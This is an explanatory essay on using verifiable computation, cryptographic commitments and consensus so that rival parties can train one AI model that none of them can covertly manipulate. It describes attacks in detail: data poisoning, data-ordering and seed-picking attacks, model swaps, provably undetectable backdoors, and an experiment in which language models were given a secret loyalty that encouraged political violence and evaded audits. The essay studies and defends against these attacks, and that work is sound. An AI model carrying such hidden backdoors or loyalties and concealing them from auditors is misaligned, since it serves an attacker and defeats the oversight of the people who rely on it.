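# Verifiable computation and consensus for AI systems that no single party can manipulate

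## Training a model among parties that do not trust one another

Verifiable computation methods let one machine check the result of another machine's calculation without having to trust that machine. Consensus protocols let a group of machines agree on a common record even when some of them send false information. Rival companies or states might combine the two to train, store and run a single AI model that none of them can secretly manipulate.

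The first of these fields grew out of the practical need to check outsourced work. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data on volunteers' home computers, could not distinguish honest results from invented ones, so it sent each piece of work to at least two machines and accepted an answer once enough copies matched. This at least doubled the work. Meanwhile, theorists had begun to ask whether a worker could return a proof along with the answer. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) gave the problem its standard form. A weak client gives a worker a function F and some inputs, the worker returns the results with a proof, and checking the proof must take substantially less effort than computing F. Early constructions were far too slow to use, but more efficient ones followed during the 2010s.

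In outsourcing, a client who trusts itself decides what F is, but a jointly trained model has no such client. Suppose four organisations, A, B, C and D, want one language model that they can all rely on. Each supplies text and machines. At most one of them is dishonest, and the honest ones do not know which. Before they start, they write a run specification, which records the agreed code, architecture, data, batch order, random seeds and settings that determine the training run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the property that a checker wants as Output = Program(Input). The four parties need that assurance too, but they also need consensus on what the program and the input are.

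### A run as a sequence of states

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time. The optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments, keeps running figures of its own from one adjustment to the next, and these make up the optimiser state. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, treat the whole process as a state machine. The state is the weights together with the optimiser state. One training step moves the machine to its next state: the model processes a batch of data, the software works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimiser updates the weights and its own figures. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as

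f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser state and d for the batch.

If the parties fix the starting state, the function f and every batch, and if their machines compute f identically, only one final model is correct. Anyone can also check part of the run on its own. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes such a check between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights with a count of the steps taken. A verifier who has both checkpoints and the data used between them can recompute the steps from one to the other. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a fuller record, called a training transcript, which contains the training code and settings, the sequence of batches and periodic snapshots of the weights.

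A training transcript proves little if the prover can choose the starting weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes the simplest forgery, in which the prover claims that the run started from its final weights. A, B, C and D therefore have to agree on the starting weights, along with everything else, before the first training step.

### Where one party can interfere

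Suppose D is the dishonest party. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks poisoning the training data as the main route of attack. An outsider can plant text on public websites but cannot control whether it survives filtering. Poisoning the smaller, mostly private data sets used in later training stages usually requires inside access. As a participant in the shared run, D is an insider from the start, so it can study the filters and write text that passes them.

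D can also leave the data alone and change its order. Order matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Imagine a model with a single weight, starting at 0, and a rule that moves the weight halfway towards the value that the batch favours. Batch 1 favours 1 and batch 2 favours 0. With batch 1 first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. With batch 2 first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general form for N steps of plain gradient descent with step size η:

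θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + smaller terms

Here Lⱼ is the model's error on the j-th batch, ∇Lⱼ is its slope and ∇²Lⱼ is its curvature. The single sum is the same whatever order the batches come in. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it depends on their order. In the toy case, the single sum contributes 0.5 and the double sum contributes either −0.25 or 0.

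Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can sabotage training by changing the order of the data. Reordering whole batches cut the test accuracy of a small image classifier from 90.5 per cent to between 78 and 80, and rearranging the individual images cut it to between 26 and 31. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news texts. They also planted a hidden trigger without altering any images, by picking genuine images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91 per cent of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68 per cent when it could not, with wide variation between runs. Ordinary poisoning worked 99 per cent of the time.

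*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a more extreme result on a toy task in modular arithmetic. Models trained with two fixed orders of the examples reached 99.5 per cent test accuracy, while random reshuffling of the same examples gave 0.30 per cent. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all of these models are tiny next to a modern language model, so it is unclear how far the effect carries over. Fixing the order in the run specification is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and an audit of the documents alone would not detect a manipulated order.

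Random seeds create a similar opportunity for manipulation. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) traces where random numbers enter training. These numbers determine which examples go into the test set and into each batch, what the initial weights are, and which parts of the network dropout (a technique against memorising) switches off at a given step. Software derives them all from a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can compute the whole sequence in advance. An attacker who controls the numbers can deprive the model of examples from certain classes or spoil its initial weights. Prabhu and colleagues found software that sets the seed from a fixed string or from the clock. Even if the software is sound, D can exploit being allowed to choose the seed by trying thousands in private and proposing the one whose results it likes best, and the run will still follow the specification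 exactly.

Shumailov and colleagues list parts of a training system where an ordering attack could take place: the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the sampling software and the component that fetches data ahead of time. They add that different organisations may control these components in a large run. This is normal for A, B, C and D.

Arithmetic is a subtler problem, because machines can get different results even when everyone is honest. Computers round as they go, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Arun and colleagues point out that different chips often add in different orders. If the parties tolerate small mismatches for this reason, D can try to hide a deliberate change inside the tolerance.

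The parties also have to merge their work. Commonly, each party processes a share of the batch and proposes adjustments to the model's weights, and the group averages the proposals. If parties A, B and C each propose raising a weight by 1 and D proposes lowering it by 7, the average is −1 and the weight falls.

D might also interfere with the evaluation by adding the test questions to the training data to inflate the score, or by misreporting the score. It might train a poisoned model separately and substitute it for the real one just before release, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. A substitution can also happen once the model is in service. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that people who reach a model only through an opaque online interface cannot verify which version they are using.

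### What counts as covert influence

Covert influence is a change that one party makes to a model's behaviour without the agreement or knowledge of the others. Agreement has to cover the behaviour, not just the training files. For example, if A, B and C approve a million documents from D without knowing that D planted a few hundred to teach the model to recommend D's products, D's influence is still covert.

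The definition covers both attacks that Banerjee and Aarne distinguish. Sabotage makes the model worse, and subversion makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only under conditions known to the attacker. It also includes secret loyalties, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as covertly advancing a specific principal's interests while the model appears to operate normally.

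Some neighbouring problems fall outside it.

- Open disagreement. B wants more legal texts in the training data, the others object, and the group votes. B may get its way and the model will behave differently, but everybody knows why.
- Theft of weights. If C copies the finished model and sells it, C has breached confidentiality. The model itself behaves as before.
- Unintended misbehaviour. A model may flatter its users or invent facts although every party followed the specification. No party made that change, and proof of a correct run will not remove it.

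From outside, the last case can look just like sabotage. A verified record of the run helps to tell them apart because it can rule out a departure from the specification as the cause, though it cannot explain the fault.

### Kinds of adversary, and how many

Cryptographers classify dishonest parties by what they are prepared to do. Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011) defines a semi-honest party as one that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. Such a party threatens the privacy of A's data but not the correctness of the model. A Byzantine party, which cryptographers usually call malicious, may do anything, including telling A one thing and B another.

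Real organisations often sit somewhere between the two. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies parties that will cheat in any way they can but do not want to be caught. A rational party cheats only when it expects to gain from it. If it gains G when it escapes detection, loses L when the others catch it, and they catch it with probability p, it cheats whenever (1 − p)G exceeds pL. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain to deter cheating. Such a penalty may deter a contractor who would skip training steps to save electricity, but it is a poor basis for security when a party could gain lasting control over a model that three rival states use. The safer assumption for the running example is that D is Byzantine.

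The other half of the assumption is that at most f of the n parties are Byzantine. Here n is 4 and f is 1. Four is the smallest group in which the classical agreement protocols can tolerate one Byzantine member.

An organisation counts towards f when its machines or keys deviate from the protocol, even if its leaders are honest and a single employee is responsible. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The headline put the damage at $10 million. The company denied that the loss exceeded that sum and that its large language models were affected, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. In a shared run, one such employee at A would account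 for the only faulty organisation the run can tolerate, and a second at B would exceed that limit.

Collusion can also defeat checks by recomputation. Suppose that A, B, C and D train a model together, and that for each step D computes, the group picks one of the other three at random to recompute it. If D acts alone, the checker is always honest and catches any altered step. If C is colluding with D, an altered step passes one time in three, when C is picked as the checker. Colluding parties can also pool the private information each has seen, sign each other's false statements and give matching accounts.

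Systems differ in how much collusion they can survive. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, several providers run the same job and a neutral referee settles any dispute, so one honest provider is enough. If all the providers return the same false result, no dispute arises for the referee to settle. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer and the program that records its work may collude.

The four parties to a contract may not all be independent. C and D, for example, may share an owner, a cloud provider or a government that can give orders to both. Allen and colleagues informally describe decentralisation as the absence of meaningful control by any single entity or small cluster of entities, and observe that many projects are decentralised in name only. The parties should therefore choose f by considering who could compel whom.

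### The building blocks

A **hash** function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length string. Under SHA-256, a standard function with a 256-bit output, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so A and B can compare two copies of a model by comparing their 32-byte hashes. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and optimiser state on an Apple M3 processor took about 2.5 seconds for a model of one billion parameters and about 15 seconds for one of eight billion. These delays are minor for a single hash but become substantial if repeated after every training step.

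A **digital signature** ties a message to its sender. The sender signs with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new message. If party A signs "the state after step 5,000 has hash X" for party B, and the same sentence with hash Y for party C, the two signatures together prove that A made conflicting claims.

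A **commitment** works like a sealed envelope. Balan and colleagues require that it reveal nothing about its contents (hiding) and that its author cannot later open it to something different (binding). B might commit to a set of test questions before training and open the commitment afterwards, so that nobody can train on the questions and B cannot swap them. If the contents are easy to guess, a hash of them alone does not hide them. For example, if B hashes only "yes" or "no", D can hash both words and compare. B therefore adds a long random string before hashing and discloses it when opening the commitment.

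A **Merkle tree** commits to a large collection with a single hash. If the collection has eight documents, B hashes each one, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, giving four hashes, then two, then one, the Merkle root. To show that document 3 belongs to the collection, B supplies the document and three hashes: one for document 4, one for documents 1 and 2 together, and one for documents 5 to 8 together. A uses these to recompute the path upwards and compares the result with the root. For about a million documents, the path has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

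A **prover** claims to have done a computation correctly, and a **verifier** checks the claim. A scheme is **complete** if an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier, and **sound** if a false claim is accepted only with a stated small probability. Suppose D submits a run with k altered steps. After D has committed to the whole record, the verifier chooses which steps to recompute, picking each with probability 0.1. D goes undetected with probability 0.9^k, which is about 0.5% for 50 altered steps and 35% for ten. If D needs to alter only one step to achieve its purpose, it goes undetected 90% of the time.

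## Why inspecting the finished model is not enough

Checking a whole training run takes a great deal of computing and coordination. A, B and C could avoid most of it if they could examine the finished model and find anything that D had planted. The argument that they must check the process instead rests on four claims:

1. A dishonest party can plant behaviour that inspection of the finished model will not find.
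2. It can do this in a large language model as well as in the small models that theorists study.
3. The other parties cannot remove behaviour that they cannot find.
4. Checking the process would prevent the planting.

Each claim holds only in part.

### Which changes are easy to find

Sabotage, which makes the model worse, is fairly easy to catch. Banerjee and Aarne point out that capability benchmarks and performance monitoring reveal it. Crude tampering with the weights is also detectable. Weights set to zero are visible, and random noise raises the model's error sharply above that of the developer's logged checkpoints.

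Subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker, is harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne divide it into three grades:

- Systematic ideological bias. The model leans the same way in every context, so evaluators can find the bias by prompting it repeatedly on politically sensitive topics. Agreeing on what counts as neutral is more difficult.
- Basic backdoors. The trigger may be a phrase or signs that the model is working on government software, and tests that do not include it miss the behaviour.
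- Sophisticated secret loyalties. The model schemes for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do it but might soon.

Ordinary evaluation should therefore catch D if it makes the model worse or gives it a consistent slant. The argument for checking the process depends on backdoors and loyalties.

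### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) made the first claim precise in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They study classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. An honest trainer produces a classifier with an algorithm called Train, while a dishonest trainer uses one called Backdoor, which also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell Backdoor's classifiers from Train's with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

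The guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector with query (black-box) access can submit inputs and read the answers. An inspector with full (white-box) access can also see the architecture and every weight.

For query access, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the original classifier h. The new classifier reads each input as a message w, a bit y and a possible signature σ:

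h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

An attacker who supplies a valid signature chooses the answer through y. Only the attacker holds the signing key, so an inspector will not find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, in which processing the signatures takes a lot of computation.

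An inspector who can read the weights may notice the signature checker. A, B and C will have the weights, so they need to know what an attacker can hide from an inspector with full access.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for a method known as random Fourier features. The trainer draws the first layer of the network at random and trains only the layer above it. Each unit in the first layer computes

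φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, bᵢ is a random shift, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The classifier takes a weighted sum of these values and answers according to its sign.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector v. It then draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the bell curve, except that ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ nearly always lands very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding v to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses its sign:

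φᵢ(x + v) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

The weighted sum reverses too, and so does the answer. The trainer has run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampered only with the random choices. Telling the doctored numbers from genuine ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer publishes the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

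D could therefore pass an audit of the code and data, and even prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on them, while the model still contained a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that either a verifier must also supply the random numbers or check where they came from, or several parties must generate them jointly.

The construction has weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees both an input and its altered version can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key gives its holder no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger manipulations without it.

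Their own construction gives the key holder a real advantage and works in deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Again, the trainer changes only the random numbers in the first layer. The key lets its holder turn any input into a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output, which could produce false negatives in a screening system. The holder's advantage over people without the key grows exponentially with n/m.

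Even an inspector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage over guessing of at most on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is a hundred times m, this bound is about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily.

### What carries over to language models

None of these white-box proofs covers a large language model like the one the four parties would train. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the 2022 proof does not extend to such a model. The proof concerns a single layer whose honest weights follow a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights. In a deep model, the backdoor's effect must also pass through many layers that depend on one another. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the first problem by freezing the first layer, but language model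 training normally adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the theory to language models, using a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the honest models in that construction must contain obfuscated circuits, so it does not describe models that anyone trains today. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tests a backdoor in modern networks. Defences that examine the weights failed against it, but the paper does not prove full white-box undetectability. For language models, then, we have no proof either that D can hide a backdoor from A, B and C or that they can find it.

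What D can hide is provably limited if it acts only through the labels of poisoned training examples, meaning the responses those examples teach. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from examples is also a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as D used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, D cannot install it this way either.

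Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. One trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all sixteen positions using secret weights, both attacker and defender stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

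The difficulty for A, B and C is obtaining the labelled examples, because access to the weights does not provide them. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing search tool, which worked for triggers that combined up to eight text strings but failed in most runs with ten. The search used the malicious response as its target, which auditors of a real model would first have to guess.

### An experiment with secret loyalties

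*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, from May 2026, shows how practical audits perform on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained it to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, when a user held extreme views that favoured one politician, and to behave normally otherwise.

The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that favoured the chosen politician, and the model encouraged action. In others, the user had no extreme views or held ones that favoured a different politician, and the model refused. A penalty for departing from the original model's responses kept its everyday behaviour almost unchanged. On new conversations, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time under the intended conditions.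 They showed it at most 2.5 per cent of the time when the user had no extreme views, and at most 1 per cent when the politician was different.

The auditors tried five fixed techniques, with 30 attempts for each model and level of knowledge:

- asking the model about its loyalty directly
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of a private scratchpad for it
- having it continue text outside the chat format
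- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

They also used Petri, an automated agent that holds test conversations with a model, for 20 conversations at each level.

| What the auditors knew | Best result with a fixed technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | No reliable difference from untrained models |
| Also the activation condition, but not the politician | 0 of 30 | No reliable difference |
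| Also the politician, but not the activation condition | 5 of 30 | No reliable difference |
| Both | 18% of attempts on the 7-billion model, against 4–8% with other politicians' names | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with trained models, but also in 70% with the smallest untrained model |

These are rates per attempt, so an auditor who suspects the right politician and tries thirty times has a fair chance of seeing some sign of the loyalty. A, B and C are in a somewhat similar position because they can start by testing whether the model favours D, although D may be acting for someone outside the group. The chance of detection fell when the researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into a larger body of ordinary ones. When 3.125 to 12.5 per cent of the conversations were poisoned, the loyalty still appeared 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the time under the right conditions, but no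 technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts, even when the auditors knew the politician.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each data set were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125 per cent it was 1 of 3. A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations on average, so the top rating caught very roughly a third to a half of them. These counts are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The poisoned conversations were easy to spot because they openly encouraged extreme acts, and subtler poison can pass such filters.

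### Looking inside the model

All of these audits worked from the outside, and access to the models' internals might have improved the results. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* summarises an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and other groups tried to discover them. Direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret, did recover hidden objectives. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoored "sleeper agent" models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

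These successes are the best reason to doubt that inspection must fail. However, researchers planted the behaviour in order to study it, and it is unclear whether the probes would work on a model deliberately trained to evade them. The loyalty experiment did not use white-box methods.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The parties might not need to find a backdoor to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15 per cent chance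 of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to learn which inputs P gets wrong.

The same idea provably removes backdoors from some machine learning models just by querying them. It works only if the correct answers closely follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such pattern is known for requests like summarising a report or writing a program, so the method does not yet help with language models.

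Other remedies have gaps too. Averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can cancel a backdoor that depends on small changes, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design the backdoor to need larger ones. Routine fine-tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper shows that an attacker can replace any network with three copies of itself and a majority vote. Changing any single weight then leaves the answer the same, so gradient descent, the usual training method, makes no adjustments. Somebody reading the weights could probably spot the three copies.

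### What checking the process adds

Kaneko sorts earlier backdoors by how they enter the model. In all the known cryptographic ones, the attacker tampers with the random numbers, edits the weights or chooses the model's function directly, rather than working through the labels of poisoned data. Draguns and colleagues, for example, write cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If A, B and C check every training step and control the random numbers, D cannot use any of these routes.

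D can still poison the data. Kaneko's theorem limits how well D can hide a trigger rule this way, but only if the rule enters through the labels alone. It does not cover training inputs that D has tailored to a secret key. Checking the process makes data inspection more useful, because the parties can confirm that the data they inspected is the data that trained the model.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form than the four claims suggest. A, B and C cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that a language model is free of planted behaviour, but nobody has shown that inspection must always fail. They have good reason to verify the process, but should still inspect the data and the finished model.

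## What a shared training system must guarantee

Before A, B and C can check a training run, they must agree on what counts as a sound one. Ten requirements follow from the places where D could interfere. Each requirement needs a test, because an honest party has no way to check a promise such as "the data is secure".

### Before the first step

Before using any input, including the text, the filters that select it and the evaluation questions, the parties must fix it and publish a commitment to it. The system meets this requirement if everything that enters a stage of training matches a commitment made before that stage began. This stops D from rewriting its documents once it sees how the model is developing, but it does not help if the documents were bad from the start. *Federated Forensics* (2026), on shared training among investigative agencies, gives the example of criminals who doctor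 messages that the police later seize and use as training data, a problem that no mechanism inside the system can correct.

A quorum, meaning enough parties to make a decision final, must approve the run specification. In the running example, a quorum is three of the four parties. The test is whether every recorded step refers to a specification with three valid signatures, and whether changes during the run go through the same vote. *Multi-Party Authorization of Maintenance Prescriptions on a Permissioned Blockchain* (2026) describes a small industrial system built this way, in which a plant operator, an equipment supplier, a maintenance contractor and an auditor share one ledger. The auditor must approve the supplier's decision policy, its risk limit and the key for verifying proofs before the ledger accepts any maintenance instruction.

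The system must prevent any party from manipulating the random seeds. It fails this requirement if D could change a seed, or learn it early, by sending its contribution last or withholding it. The parties should draw the seeds only after they have committed to the data and signed the specification. Otherwise D could tailor its documents to a batch order it already knows.

### During the run

Execution must be correct, meaning that each recorded state is the one the specification produces from the previous state. A claim to meet this requirement should state the probability that a single altered step goes unnoticed. The parties should also record the run as it happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that it may be impossible to know whether a training transcript is the only one that could have led to the final weights, so a transcript written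 afterwards is weaker evidence. The checker must also be independent of the party whose work it checks. This is hard to arrange in joint science projects, where, according to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one institution can be collaborator, infrastructure operator, model user and auditor at once.

All parties must see the same history. If D reports one state to A and another to B, A and B may each check a valid run that the other has never seen. Any two honest parties must have identical records, or the shorter record must match the beginning of the longer one.

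The system must keep each party's data confidential, and the model weights too if the parties choose. To test whether it does, they first need a list of what each party may learn. *Federated Forensics* sets out what each participant sees, what it can infer from that and what it can influence. Even if the files are encrypted, the number of samples an agency declares reveals its caseload, and a long absence can point to a sensitive operation. A finished model that has memorised rare examples can also leak them to anyone who receives it.

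When a check fails, the evidence must identify the cheater. A should be able to hand it to an outsider who trusts none of the four, and the outsider should reach the same answer. Framing an honest party must also be infeasible. Without such evidence, D could ruin one run after another without consequence. This is why the maintenance ledger records every hand-over as a separate transaction.

The run must make progress even if one party stops. The parties can test this by disconnecting each party in turn and checking whether the others can resume from the last agreed state within an agreed time. No party may therefore hold the only copy of a data set or a key.

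### The finished model and the equipment

Releasing, altering or deleting the model must require a joint decision. For each operation, the parties list the smallest set of people and keys that could carry it out, and check that the set spans a quorum of organisations. Deletion is the hardest to verify because nobody can prove that no copy survives. The best available evidence is that no single party ever held a complete, readable copy.

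Finally, no party may be the sole supplier of a component or be able to update one alone. This applies to chips, compilers, and the checking software itself. The test for each component is whether any party could change it without the others noticing.

Arms-control inspectors have long worked on this problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, has the host country certify inspection equipment and the monitoring country authenticate it, and either can veto the design. The monitoring country may not bring "black boxes". *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* goes further by having the host supply the hardware that processes the secret measurement and the inspecting party supply the firmware that runs on it. Each side brings its own unit to receive the non-secret result.

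AI chips are much harder to inspect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can tamper with the design, the silicon or the packaging, and nobody can patch such a flaw after installation. The paper's monitoring device therefore does not rely on a processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters copy the traffic so that each side can watch the components it distrusts. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* has the same aim.

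| Requirement | Attack it answers | Family of mechanism | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs fixed before use | Swapping or tailoring data during the run | Commitments, Merkle trees | The data was sound when the parties committed to it |
| Specification approved by a quorum | Slipping in a changed setting or filter | Signatures, consensus protocols | The signers understood what they approved, and at most f were dishonest |
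| Randomness nobody can steer | Seed picking, doctored starting weights | Joint random-number protocols | Too few parties collude to predict or bias the result |
| Correct execution | Altered steps, harmful contributions | Replay, proofs, attested hardware; robust aggregation where nobody can recompute a contribution | An honest checker, sound cryptography or untampered chips, depending on the method |
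| One history shown to all | Equivocation | Consensus protocols | At most f parties are Byzantine |
| Confidential data and weights | Reading rivals' data, copying the model | Multi-party computation, attested hardware, in theory obfuscation | Limited collusion or trustworthy chips, and a model that does not leak its data |
| Evidence that identifies the cheater | Anonymous sabotage, framing | Signed records, dispute procedures | Nobody has stolen a signing key |
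| Progress despite a party that stops | Withholding work, data or keys | Spare copies, consensus protocols, divided keys | Enough parties stay connected |
| Joint release and deletion | Model swaps, unilateral release | Divided keys, joint authorisation | No complete copy exists elsewhere |
| No component from one party alone | Backdoored chips, compilers or updates | Open designs, independent builds, comparison across different hardware | The separate suppliers do not collude |

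### Where the requirements conflict

Checking is easiest when the checker can see everything, but confidentiality forbids that. Nuclear inspection has the same difficulty. Philippe and Glaser (2014) explain that secrecy about warheads makes it hard for an honest host to convince the inspector, and that the inspector cannot be sure a fake warhead would fail inspection. Sending people to the site does not solve this for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

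The usual compromise is for the parties to agree on the question and have a program, rather than a person, examine the data. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the participants could inspect the code before running it on private data from several organisations. A, B and C could use such a program to rate D's training conversations and see only the worst ones. However, a person browsing the data might notice a problem that nobody thought to have the program check for.

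A second conflict is between safety and liveness. In distributed computing, safety means that honest parties never accept conflicting results, and liveness means that the system keeps producing results. Suppose B stops responding at step 5,000. A and C cannot tell whether B has failed or D has cut B's connection. If they must wait for B, any party can halt the run by not responding. If any two parties may carry on, A and B might continue one version while C and D continue another. Requiring three signatures avoids both problems when one party stops responding, but the run has to stop when two do.

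Deliberate shutdown makes this harder. A party that discovers a backdoor wants to stop the model at once, but if any honest party can stop it alone, so can D. The parties can require different numbers of signatures for different decisions. Pausing might take two, which ensures that at least one signer is honest, while resuming or releasing the model might take three.

If anyone can join and every member has a vote, D can join a thousand times under fake identities. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet on machines that the operator neither owns nor supervises. Its title calls the training permissionless, but a single authority decides which machines may take part and can bar one machine or every machine registered under an identity. This protects the run by giving one party control of admission. Four named organisations can avoid the problem by keeping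 membership closed and voting on any newcomer, though they still have to ask who owns the newcomer.

Making training reproducible can slow it down, because machines that must produce identical results cannot always use the fastest order of operations. Ordinary training is not reproducible, and Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot repeat a run may struggle to rule out foul play. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* proposes certifying each step as it happens, using security features of modern hardware. This avoids repeating the run, but the parties have to trust the hardware.

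A full record also takes a lot of storage. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the complete state at every step would create major bottlenecks. For a model with eight billion parameters, each snapshot would hold three four-byte numbers per parameter, one for the weight and two for the optimiser. That is 96 gigabytes per snapshot, or 9.6 petabytes for 100,000 snapshots.

### What existing proposals ask for

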